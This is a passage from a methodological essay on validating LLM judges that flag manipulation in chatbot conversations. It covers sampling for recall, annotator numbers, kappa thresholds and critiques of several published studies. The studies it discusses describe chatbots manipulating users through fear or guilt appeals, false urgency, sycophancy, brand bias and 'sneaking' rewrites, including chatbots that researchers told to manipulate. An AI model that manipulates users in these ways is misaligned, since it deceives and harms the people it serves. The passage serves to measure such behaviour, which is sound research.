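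Small samples also tend to overstate the judge's recall. If 2% of the unflagged conversations are manipulative, a sample of 150 will contain none of them about 5% of the time, and the estimated recall will be 100%. The effect is also uneven in less extreme samples. One fewer manipulative conversation in the sample would have raised the estimate from 48% to 58%, but one more would have lowered it only to 41%.

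*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a document search has a true recall of 25%, but samples of 100 from the retrieved and unretrieved documents give an average estimate of 31%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system by the estimate alone have an incentive to read fewer documents, since they are then less likely to find one the system missed.

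Reporting an interval removes that incentive, because smaller samples give wider intervals. But in Webber's simulations of legal searches, where relevant documents are rare, 95% intervals from the standard normal approximation contained the true recall only 86% of the time, and those from a method that ignored the different sampling rates did so only 70% of the time. Webber recommends simulating many plausible totals for each group, given the sample, and reporting the range that covers the middle 95% of the resulting recalls. These intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time.

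Annotators' mistakes can also have a large effect. Each positive in the unflagged sample adds about 65 conversations to the estimate, so one mistaken label would account for the difference between 48% and 58%. If annotators wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, one or two of the three positives are probably mistakes. It is therefore worth having several annotators read every conversation in the unflagged sample. Rechecking only the three positives could remove false positives but would not find manipulation that the annotators had overlooked.

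Reporting only the judge's misses as a share of all items can hide low recall when positives are rare. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 1% of items are positive. An audit showing that misses make up at most 0.5% of all items guarantees only that recall is at least 50%.

### Spending the labels better

Stratifying by the judge's label improves the estimate of precision far more than the estimate of recall. A simple random sample of 300 conversations from the same population would contain about 9 that the judge had flagged, too few to estimate precision well. It would also contain about 6 manipulative conversations that the judge had missed, compared with 3 in the stratified sample. The estimate of recall would typically be off by about 15 percentage points with either design.

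One remedy is to read more unflagged conversations. In Webber's simulations, giving 20% of the labels to retrieved documents and 80% to unretrieved ones produced nearly the narrowest intervals for recall under a range of conditions. But reading fewer flagged conversations makes the estimate of precision less certain. With 60 instead of 150, the margin of error on a precision of 60% grows from 8 percentage points to 12. The split should depend on whether an error in recall or in precision would do more damage to the study's conclusion.

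A more efficient approach is to look for missed cases where they are most likely to be. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that platforms can estimate the recall of their automated moderation at a reasonable cost by using a trained classifier to stratify the posts. The EU law they consider requires platforms to report accuracy, which they interpret as precision and recall. A judge's own score can also be used to stratify items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts items by the judge's confidence and divides them into groups of equal size.

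For example, suppose that 700 of the 9,700 unflagged conversations scored just below the judge's cut-off. If 20% of these and 0.6% of the other 9,000 are manipulative, the judge has missed 194 manipulative conversations. A simple random sample of 150 unflagged conversations would estimate that total with a typical error of about 111. Drawing 50 of the 150 from just below the cut-off and 100 from the rest reduces the error to about 80. A simple random sample would need about 290 labels to do as well.

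With this method, annotators may miss a kind of manipulation that the judge does not recognise and confidently gives a low score. Those conversations end up in the large low-score group, where annotators read few of them. Using another model's score, or a search for phrases typical of a tactic, to define some of the strata reduces this risk. *Metric Match* (2026) similarly uses labels from several models to pick texts for people to label, though this will not help if all the models miss the same manipulation as the judge.

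Stratifying by topic is also useful. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the rate of human review saves the most labels when the judge predicts human ratings well in one large group and poorly elsewhere. Chatbot traffic may fit this pattern. In Sharma and colleagues' study, about 40% of conversations were about software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If annotators confirm that the judge rarely errs on coding conversations, they can spend most of their time on personal ones.

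### Clear cases and hard cases at Google DeepMind

Clear-case and challenge sets serve a different purpose from samples of the population. A clear-case set is a cheap first test. A judge that misses blatant threats probably has a faulty prompt, which the researcher can fix before paying for more labels. A challenge set shows which distinctions the judge gets wrong. Akbulut and colleagues used both, and readers could easily misinterpret the scores.

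Their judge looked for eight cues in a chatbot's replies:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or vilifying an out-group
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them
- making users doubt their own perception

The researchers collected 499 replies from 271 conversations, some from earlier versions of their experiments with people and some from dialogues in which a language model played the user. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 annotations, and outside experts and the research team added more. Checking every reply for every cue takes 3,992 decisions, so there were too few crowd annotations for two people to make each decision.

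The clear-case set contained obvious positive and negative examples of each cue, with reference labels from two to five university professors who study manipulation, deception, persuasion and influence. On this set, the judge had an accuracy of 0.948, precision of 0.928 and recall of 0.938.

The researchers built the challenge set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, taking up to 100 per cue. The set therefore had many positives and borderline cases but no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply from written definitions and examples, and the researchers compared their labels with those of an updated judge, which had an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699.

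The drop in the judge's accuracy from 95% to 57% can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because the challenge set had different annotators as well as different replies. A judge that matched the professors might still disagree with the two people who labelled the hard cases. Overall accuracy also depends on the share of hard replies. If the judge is right on 94.8% of easy replies and 57.3% of hard ones, its accuracy is 91% when one reply in ten is hard and 76% when half are. Neither set shows what share of replies in real traffic is hard.

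Even the clear-case figures do not carry over to ordinary replies, where the judge's false-alarm rate is probably much lower. If the researchers pooled all eight cues, the three scores imply that about 39% of the clear examples were positive and that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the negatives. At that rate, if its errors were independent, the judge would wrongly flag about 31% of harmless replies for at least one of the eight cues. But it found cues in only 1.9% of replies in the researchers' synthetic conversations where the chatbot simply helped the user decide. The difference may arise because the clear negatives resembled the positives in subject or tone.

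The challenge set also provides little information about missed cases, because it contains only replies that the earlier judge flagged. In the example of 10,000 conversations, it would exclude all 194 manipulative conversations that the judge missed. An updated judge could flag every manipulative conversation in the set and still have a recall of only 48% in the population. To find the types of manipulation that both versions miss, annotators have to read conversations that neither version flagged.

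Akbulut and colleagues then had experts label a small number of the challenge replies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. They conclude that the judge agrees with experts more than laypeople do, and suggest that it has captured a "more stable, albeit conservative" representation of the cues.

The evidence for this is weak, because both alphas are close to zero. If half the replies were positive, an alpha of 0.15 would mean that the experts and the judge agreed on about 58 of every 100, and −0.046 would mean that the experts and laypeople agreed on about 48. A judge that agrees with experts only slightly more often than chance is a poor substitute for them. The gap could also be luck, because with 50 such replies the typical error in the difference between two alphas is about 0.2, about as large as the gap.

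More likely, the written definitions did not settle the hard cases. This also weakens the judge's accuracy figure of 0.573, which was measured against labels that the experts mostly did not agree on. Calculating alpha among the experts on the same replies would help show whether trained people can agree on these cases.

The researchers ran experiments on public policy, finance and health, but were careful to count manipulative cues only in the public-policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on that subject. Their synthetic dialogues, however, are a risky source of test items. When the researchers told the chatbot to manipulate, the judge found cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real ones. They suggest that simulated users interact differently, so a judge that performs well on synthetic dialogues may do worse on real conversations.

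### Fifty conversations behind 1.5 million labels

Sharma and colleagues ran early versions of their judge on Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. From the English ones, they selected 50 across the predicted levels of severity, oversampling severe cases. One annotator rated each conversation on seven four-level severity scales, giving 350 ratings. Three scales measured the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and four covered related factors, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot.

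| Judge | Same level as the annotator | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.29% (260 of 350) | 96.29% (337 of 350) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.71% (265 of 350) | 90.29% (316 of 350) |

Sharma and colleagues chose Opus because it made fewer large errors. The potential to distort actions was one of the harder scales to match.

These figures are less certain than 350 ratings would suggest. The margin of error on the 74% would be about 5 points if the ratings were independent, but the seven ratings of each conversation are likely to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where all seven always are, the effective sample size is 50 and the margin is 12 points. With only one annotator, it is also impossible to tell how many of the 90 mismatches were the judge's mistakes and how many were ratings another person would have disputed.

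The scores also come from a deliberately severe set of 50 conversations, but the study's main findings concern rare labels in random traffic. The judge rated 0.076% of that traffic, roughly 1,140 conversations, as severe for distorting reality. A cheaper model had first screened out most of the traffic, leaving 110,233 conversations for the judge. If the judge wrongly rated only 0.7% of those as severe, its mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 1,140. A judge with that error rate would have about a 70% chance of making no such mistake in a test on 50 harmless conversations.

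Conversations that users rate also differ from ordinary ones. The screening model let through 21.6% of a sample of 5,000 rated conversations but only 7.35% of the random traffic. Sharma and colleagues used the rated sample to test the screening model and found that it wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the main judge considered moderate or severe on any scale. The test used no human labels, so it could not reveal conversations that both models missed.

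The researchers checked the rarest labels least thoroughly. These labels recorded signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user's regret. The judge found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The researchers revised the judge's instructions until its output matched their own judgment on "a handful" of positive examples. They found no examples of distorted value judgments.

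The researchers argue that a judge prone to false alarms would have produced many of them when they searched the larger dataset for examples. This is reasonable evidence that false alarms are uncommon, but when the true rate is a few in 10,000, even uncommon false alarms can outnumber real cases. The examples also can't serve as a test, because the researchers had already used them to adjust the judge. Even if five new flags were all correct, the 95% interval for precision would extend down to about 48%.

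Privacy may explain some of these choices, since the researchers could not read a random sample of chats without permission. But with permission to read 100 randomly chosen conversations from the 1,140 that the judge rated severe, they would have learned more about their headline figure than they did from the 350 ratings. They could have estimated the judge's precision with a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. If only some users agreed, the researchers could use the judge's ratings to check whether those users' conversations resembled the rest.

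## How many annotators and how many conversations

Sharma and colleagues tested their judge on 50 conversations labelled by one annotator, and other teams that label manipulation have chosen very different numbers. Comparing these studies requires three counts. The number of annotators per item affects how reliable each reference label is. The number of items affects how precisely researchers can estimate measures such as recall. The total number of annotators affects whether the results reflect the codebook or a few people's habits.

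In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored 13,000 simulated conversations for 15 manipulation strategies, and people also scored 1,680 of them. *The Company You Keep* (Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question, whether chatbots encourage or correct users who describe manipulating or exploiting other people.

| Study | Items | Annotators per item | Annotators in the pool |
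|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 50 Claude conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues | 98 chatbot turns | 2 | 2 |
| Smith and colleagues | 100 chatbot replies | 2 | 2 |
| Yue and colleagues | 1,680 simulated conversations | 2 | 14 |
| Henestrosa and colleagues | 55 chatbot replies | 3 | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | 3 | 17 |
| Khanna and colleagues | 220 reality-show dialogues | 5 | 5 |

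In this table, "three annotators" can mean three people per item or three people in total. Wang and colleagues had 17 students, who each labelled about 700 of the 4,000 film dialogues on average. Henestrosa and colleagues had the same three people label everything. Their majority vote matched the judge on 82.7% of the 55 replies, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and the researchers acknowledge that at least two outside annotators would have made the labels more reliable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports all three counts for each of its ten datasets, which is worth copying. Its test, covered in the next section, needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

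### Annotators per item

Suppose that each label is the item's true score plus a random error by the annotator. The reliability of one annotator, $r$, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between items, so $1 - r$ is the share that comes from error. Averaging the labels of $k$ annotators keeps the real differences and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

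$$R = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. $R$ tells the researcher how well the average from this group would match the average from another group of the same size. Solving for $k$ gives the number of annotators needed to reach a target:

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

For a target of 0.8, this simplifies to $4(1-r)/r$.

| Reliability of one annotator | Comparable published figure | Annotators needed for 0.8 | Reliability with three annotators |
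|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Kappa of 0.596 on Wang and colleagues' yes/no label | 3 | 0.82 |
| 0.43 | Kappa of 0.429 on Khanna and colleagues' tactic labels | 6 | 0.69 |
| 0.15 | Within the 0.087 to 0.295 range of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists | 23 | 0.35 |

A reliability of 0.8 is a strict standard. If half the items are manipulative, yes/no reference labels with that reliability are right about 95% of the time.

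Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a task where people rate how similar two words are. They collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs, twice. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, while the averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They recommend reporting alpha for both single and averaged ratings, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the labels that researchers use. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs for individual annotators should also apply to combined labels, so researchers have to justify the conventional 0.8 target themselves.

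The formula fits manipulation labels less neatly than word ratings, because it makes several assumptions:

- **Annotators are interchangeable.** If one annotator is strict and another lenient, the result depends on which of them read the item.
- **Annotators make their errors independently.**
- **Kappa can stand in for $r$.** The formula uses an intraclass correlation, which is designed for numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh cite a proof that this is equivalent to a kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size. A yes/no label has only one size of disagreement, so ordinary kappa is a reasonable substitute.
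- **The researcher uses the average.** On a yes/no label, the average is the share of annotators who flagged the item. A majority vote discards some of that information, and Wong and Paritosh know of no established coefficient for its reliability.

Kappa also depends on prevalence, so the number of annotators needed changes with the mix of items. In the first section's example, the same two annotators had a kappa of 0.58 at 50% prevalence and 0.18 at 2%. The formula gives three annotators in the first case and about 18 in the second. A researcher should therefore estimate $r$ on the same mix of items that the final test will use.

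### What a majority vote adds

Most teams use a majority vote, and its accuracy is easy to calculate directly if annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If annotators make independent errors and are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. Voting helps much less when annotators are only slightly better than chance. If each is right 60% of the time, three annotators reach 65% and five reach 68%. Reaching 90% would take about 40 annotators.

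For rare labels, the kind of mistake annotators make also matters. The next table covers the same annotators, who each catch 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flag 5% of the others, when 2% of conversations are manipulative. The last column shows the recall a researcher would measure for a judge with the same error rates, if its errors are independent of the annotators'.

| Annotators per item | Manipulative conversations labelled correctly | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Positive reference labels that are correct | Measured recall of the judge |
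|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.7% | 72% | 59% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.1% | 94% | 76% |

With one annotator, three quarters of the "manipulative" reference labels are wrong, and the judge's failures to reproduce them count as errors. Even with a majority vote of three annotators, the judge's measured performance is about 20 points below its true performance.

### When annotators share a misunderstanding

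Both calculations fail when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the codebook does not say whether flattery counts as manipulation, and all the annotators make the same wrong assumption. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but they are all wrong on the same 10% of items. A majority of three is then right 87% of the time instead of 90%, a majority of five is right 89% of the time instead of 94%, and adding more annotators cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

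The agreement figures would not reveal this problem, because shared mistakes count as agreement. If half the items are manipulative and annotators mislabel both kinds of item equally often, kappa is 0.36 when two annotators err independently and 0.64 with the shared misreading. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three annotators would then appear to be enough instead of eight, although their combined labels would be worse.

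Adding annotators from the same team will probably not solve this, since they attended the same training and may have helped write the rule. The outside annotator suggested for calibration rounds, who works only from the codebook, is a better check. The researcher should read the items where that person disagrees with an otherwise unanimous group.

### How many conversations

The number of items depends on how precisely the researcher needs to know the judge's recall. In a random sample, only the truly manipulative conversations provide information about recall. With $n$ of them, the approximate 95% margin of error is

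$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{recall})}{n}}$$

For a judge with a recall of 80%, this gives:

| Manipulative conversations in the sample | Margin of error on recall | Random sample needed at 5% prevalence | Random sample needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 points | 600 | 3,000 |
| 62 | 10 points | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 8 points | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 246 | 5 points | 4,920 | 24,600 |

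Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many conversations. At small counts the interval is also lopsided. If the judge catches 24 of 30 manipulative conversations, its observed recall is 80%, and the 95% Wilson interval, which is more accurate at small counts, runs from 63% to 90%.

The sample sizes in the table yield the target number of manipulative conversations only on average. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 10,000 has about an even chance of containing at least 100 manipulative conversations, and a researcher needs about 11,700 to be 95% sure of getting that many. At a minute per conversation, one annotator would need 167 hours to label the 10,000, and three annotators who each labeled all of them would need 500 hours in total.

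Stratified sampling makes the annotation affordable, but the table no longer applies. By the formula above, the 93 manipulative conversations in the previous section's stratified sample would be more than enough for a 10-point margin, yet the weighted interval for recall ran from 24% to 82%. The weighted interval is therefore the one to use when planning the sample size.

When labels apply to single replies, the sample size needs another correction, because replies from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. If a judge misses one appeal to guilt, it will probably miss the same chatbot's next one. A standard adjustment divides the number of manipulative replies by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of manipulative replies per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's results on replies from the same conversation. With a correlation of 0.5, a sample of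 100 manipulative replies, five from each of 20 conversations, is as informative as about 33 independent ones.

### Annotators in the pool

Labeling more conversations does not reduce error that comes from differences between annotators. Suppose trained annotators differ in strictness, so that the share of conversations they flag varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With two annotators, these differences alone will typically put the prevalence estimate off by about 2 points, whether they read 100 conversations or 10,000. With ten annotators, the typical error is about 1 point.

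In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when researchers ignore this. They repeatedly sampled real datasets, including the chatbot conversations in *DICES*, to simulate one model that answered as the annotators did and another with 30% of its answers randomly changed. They then tested whether comparing the models' accuracy could tell them apart.

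In one version of the simulation, each sampled annotator labelled every conversation, as in the real study. In the other, the researchers drew new annotators for each conversation, which wrongly treats every label as independent. With 5,000 labels, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.045 in the first version and 0.019 in the second, so treating the labels as independent made the evidence look stronger than it was.

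The effect was larger on a dataset of social media comments, where the same small group labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, finding a significant difference in accuracy took 2,500 labels instead of 500. Many manipulation studies also have a few people each label many items.

A validation should therefore calculate its confidence intervals by resampling annotators as well as items, which requires recording who gave each label. Resampling annotators works poorly with a pool of two or three, which is too small to show how much annotators vary in general. It also helps to rotate partners so that one pair's shared habits don't determine a large block of labels. Wang and colleagues did this by avoiding giving the same pairs of students the same dialogues.

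### More conversations or more annotators

With a fixed budget, every extra annotator per item means fewer items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant by asking either 1,000 people to try one meal each or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. They argue that more items help most when measuring whether a model matches the majority vote, but that measuring whether it reproduces the range of human opinion requires more annotators, often over ten per item.

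*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a statistical model to five sets of labels and ran simulations to look for the smallest budget that could reliably distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. When it scored accuracy against the most common label, one or two annotators per item were most efficient for four of the five sets. The fifth set, which had 12 categories, needed 100 per item. When it compared the full spread of labels instead, the best number ranged from 40 to 240 per item.

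These large numbers are not a literal guide for studies of manipulation. For *DICES*, the most efficient design for comparing the spread of labels used 500 labels with 80 annotators per item, or about six conversations. Six conversations may be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same smooth distribution, but they could not cover the main tactics in a codebook. The researchers also say they could not afford to check their results against newly collected labels.

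Other studies also find that the number of annotators and items needed depends on the measure. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that labelling a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than labelling half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) finds that, for numerical ratings, comparing models by average error required at least 25 annotators per item, even with 1,000 items. When the measure counted which model was closer on each item, adding items helped more than adding annotators. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that a common set-up for human ratings, with three workers and 100 items, has too little statistical power under typical assumptions.

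Most of this research compares two models, whereas a validation usually measures how good one judge is. Noisy reference labels lower both models' scores by similar amounts, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but the noise still lowers a single judge's score.

Suppose a researcher can pay for 1,500 labels on conversations from an experiment in which 20% of conversations are manipulative. The annotators and the judge each catch 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, and their errors are independent. The researcher could collect one label on each of 1,500 conversations or three on each of 500.

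| Design | Conversations | Positive reference labels | Measured recall | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator each | 1,500 | 300 | 65% | 5 points |
| Three annotators each, majority vote | 500 | 93 | 78% | 8 points |
| Three annotators each, and two more if the three disagree | About 440 | 83 | 80% | 9 points |

The judge's true recall is 80%. The single-label design gives the narrowest interval, from about 60% to 70%, but that interval excludes the true value. The estimate is too low because 60 of the design's 300 positive labels are false, and the judge correctly leaves most of those conversations unflagged. The design with three annotators is off by about 2 points, well within its margin of error.

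If the researcher only wants to choose between this judge and one with a recall of 70%, the single-label design is better. The measured gap would be 8 points instead of 10, but it would be about 2.0 times its standard error. With three annotators per item, the gap would be nearly 10 points but only 1.5 times its standard error, because there are so few positive conversations. This agrees with the simulations that favour more items. Both ratios are calculated as if the two judges' errors were independent.

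The last design in the table uses the same budget more efficiently. If the first three annotators agree, two more labels could not change the majority, so the researcher collects the extra two only when they disagree. This happens for 21% of conversations, so the average is 3.4 labels per conversation instead of 5, and every conversation still gets the label that a majority of five would give it. The researcher should still calculate agreement from the first three labels on all conversations, because the extra labels cover only those on which the first three annotators disagreed.

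### Choosing the numbers from a pilot

No standard sample size exists for validating labels of manipulation, but a pilot can supply most of what the calculation needs. The following procedure seems reasonable:

1. Ask three to five annotators to label the same 100 or so items independently, after the calibration rounds and with the same mix of items as the final test.
2. Calculate kappa or alpha and its interval, and use $4(1-r)/r$ to find the number of annotators per item. If the reference label will be a majority vote, round up to an odd number.
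3. Choose an acceptable margin of error for recall, find the number of manipulative conversations it needs, and divide by the prevalence expected in the sample.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get the cost in labels. If it is too high, collect extra labels only where annotators disagree, stratify the sample, or accept a wider margin and report it.

The annotators in the 1,500-label example have a kappa of 0.56 at 20% prevalence. The formula gives 3.1 annotators, so three fall just short of the target, with a combined reliability of 0.79. A researcher might reasonably accept that. For a 10-point margin on recall, the study needs 62 manipulative conversations, which requires 310 conversations in total and 930 labels.

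Uncertainty in the pilot's kappa can considerably change the number of annotators needed. If two annotators label 100 items, half of them manipulative, and reach a kappa of 0.60, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, which corresponds to between six and two annotators per item. Having more people label the pilot narrows the interval, and planning for its lower end is safer if the budget allows.

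*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a method that works for yes/no labels and doesn't rely on the Spearman-Brown formula. The researcher repeatedly splits the pilot annotators into two groups, combines the labels within each group, and scores one group against the other. Varying the group size shows how much each extra annotator improves the score, and the researcher can stop adding people when the gain becomes small. The same curve shows how many annotators it takes to match a judge, by finding the smallest group that scores higher than the judge. Annotators who share a misunderstanding will still score well against one another, so this method doesn't replace an outside check.

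Three annotators per item are too few when the reliability of a single annotator is below about 0.57, because their combined reliability then cannot reach 0.8. Most of the manipulation studies whose agreement figures appear above fall below that threshold. Three are also too few when the label is rare and the sample is random, because a majority vote can still produce many false positives. In the 2% example, more than a quarter of the positive reference labels were wrong.

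Three annotators are also too few to estimate what share of people would call a reply manipulative, because three yes/no labels can only give shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the true share is 35%, ten annotators estimate it to within about 30 points, and 100 annotators to within about 9. A practical compromise is to have a large group label a small subset of items and report the spread of opinion only for those.

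If the pilot suggests 23 annotators per item, the researcher should return to the codebook before hiring them. Wong and Paritosh acknowledge that some readers may be uneasy about improving reliability by collecting more ratings instead of improving the instructions. That unease is justified when the ratings are used to validate a judge, because the average of 23 people who each interpret a vague rule differently can be very stable, but the judge could not infer that average from the codebook.

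## Deciding whether the judge agrees with people well enough

Once annotators have labelled the test conversations, the researcher runs the judge on the same ones, measures how well the judge's labels agree with the annotators', and decides whether the agreement is high enough. Research on manipulation has no standard rule for this decision. The main options are a fixed threshold for kappa, a correlation, a comparison with how well the annotators agree with one another, and a formal test of whether the judge could replace an annotator. A judge that makes serious mistakes can pass any of them.

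### A fixed threshold for kappa

The simplest rule is to accept a judge whose kappa with the annotators exceeds a set number, such as 0.6, where Landis and Koch's "substantial" range begins. Such a threshold is arbitrary, and it can lead to the wrong decision when the researcher pools several labels into one kappa.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, used three judges to look for six manipulative patterns in 9,240 replies from 14 chatbots. The patterns included sycophancy, brand bias (favouring the chatbot's own company) and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the chatbot to rephrase). Three annotators labelled 1,680 examples, and the judges' kappas with them were:

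| Pattern | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Posing as a person | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Fostering friendship to retain the user | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Sneaking | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Brand bias | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All six together | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

These models date from 2024, so the figures are not a guide to current judges. But they show that a judge can pass a kappa threshold overall and still fail it for particular categories. All three judges pass a threshold of 0.6 overall, and none passes it for sneaking or brand bias.

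The overall kappa is also higher than the average of the six separate ones, which is 0.58 for Gemini, probably because the patterns differ in prevalence. The judges found sneaking in 79% of replies and sycophancy in 13%. Suppose a judge labelled replies at random at those two rates, and the annotators flagged at the same rates. The judge's kappa would be 0 for each pattern but about 0.44 for the two together, because both the judge and the annotators would flag sneaking more often than sycophancy.

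Gemini's result on sycophancy shows why raw agreement cannot replace kappa. Gemini agreed with the annotators on 89% of replies, but out of every 100 replies, both flagged only about 3, and 11 were flagged by one side but not the other. The label's rarity doesn't fully explain the low kappa, since GPT-4o reached 0.73 on the same pattern.

Kran and colleagues acknowledge the low kappas but say that the averages across chatbots and patterns stay consistent whichever judge they use. This gives some support to a ranking of chatbots. But judges can produce similar averages while flagging different replies or sharing a bias, so the consistency doesn't show that any of them agrees with people on a particular pattern. Researchers should report kappa for every label and apply the threshold to each separately.

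### A correlation

Yue and colleagues had their judge, a version of GPT-4o, score each simulated conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies, for a total of 0 to 150. They compared its totals with annotators' on 1,680 conversations. The correlation was 0.459 (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸⁸), which they call "strong evidence for the consistency" between the judge and the annotators.

The small p-value shows only that the true correlation isn't zero. It is small mainly because there are 1,680 conversations, enough to make even a correlation of 0.05 statistically significant.

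The correlation is modest. Squaring it gives 0.21, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the annotators' scores. If the judge and the annotators each picked the tenth of conversations they scored highest, only about 30% of the judge's picks would also be among the annotators', assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. The overlap by chance would be 10%.

A correlation also ignores differences in level, so a judge that doubled every score would have the same correlation. In Yue and colleagues' study, the judge's totals mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. Before calculating the correlation, they rescaled each annotator's scores, and the judge's, to have the same average and spread. This is reasonable for comparing how the judge and annotators rank conversations, but the result doesn't support claims about the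 level of manipulation, such as their finding that four models had average totals above 30.

Yue and colleagues used the judge's own results to select scenarios that covered different intensities of manipulation, which often gives a higher correlation than random sampling. The correlation is also for the total score, so it does not show whether the judge can recognise any of the 15 strategies.

Whether a correlation of 0.459 is good depends on how well the annotators agree with each other. If their errors are independent, the highest correlation any judge can have with a single annotator is the square root of the annotators' correlation with each other. If two annotators correlate at 0.3, that limit is 0.55, and 0.459 is close to it. If they correlate at 0.8, the limit is 0.89, and 0.459 is well below it. Two people scored every conversation, so this calculation needs no extra labels.

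### The annotators' agreement with one another

The third rule compares the judge with the human ceiling, and accepts it if it agrees with annotators about as well as they agree with each other. For example, a 2026 study of epistemic authority reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and annotators and 0.54 between annotators. The two kappas together are more informative than 0.52 alone, which a strict threshold would reject. The comparison can also rule out a judge, such as Smith and colleagues', which agreed with the annotators far less than they agreed with each other.

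But a gap of 0.02 is much smaller than the uncertainty in most studies. With 100 items, half of them positive, a kappa of 0.54 has a margin of error of about 0.16, so a judge could appear to match the annotators even if it is considerably worse or better than them.

The comparison is also easy to tilt in the judge's favour by accident, if the researcher scores the judge against a majority vote but the annotators against each other. Suppose that half the items are manipulative, three annotators are each right on 80% of them, and the judge is right on only 75%. If all errors are independent, the kappas are:

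| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.36 |
| Judge with one annotator | 0.30 |
| Judge with the majority vote of three | 0.40 |

The judge is worse than any of the annotators. It seems to beat them because it is compared with the majority vote, which contains fewer mistakes than a single person's labels. The fair comparison is 0.30 with 0.36.

The table also shows that "ceiling" is a misleading name. A judge that was always right would have a kappa of 0.60 with each annotator, well above the annotators' 0.36 with each other. A judge that matches the human ceiling is only about as good as one more annotator, which is still poor if the annotators are poor.

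Even when the two kappas are equal, the judge and the annotators may make very different mistakes. Annotators tend to make mistakes on different items, so a majority vote corrects some of them. A judge may repeat the same mistake across all the conversations it labels, for example by never detecting false urgency. The easiest way to find such patterns is to read the items on which the judge contradicts a unanimous group of annotators.

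Researchers can also raise the score unintentionally by leaving out disputed items. Henestrosa and colleagues' judge matched the majority vote on 82.7% of the replies that had one, which were 52 of 55. On the other three, each annotator gave a different label. Counting all three as misses would lower the figure to 78%, and counting them as matches would raise it to 84%, so the effect here is small. It would be larger for named tactics. No two of Wang and colleagues' annotators chose the same technique on a quarter of the manipulative dialogues, so a score that left those out would cover only the easier three quarters. The researcher should state how many items had no majority and report the range of possible scores.

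### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to turn the comparison with annotators into a yes-or-no decision. It compares the judge with each annotator in turn, on how well they match the rest of the group. It works as follows:

1. Leave one annotator out. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out annotator.
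2. Count the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's. As a proportion of all items, this is the judge's advantage probability, $\rho^f$. The annotator's advantage probability, $\rho^h$, is the proportion on which the annotator's share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both.
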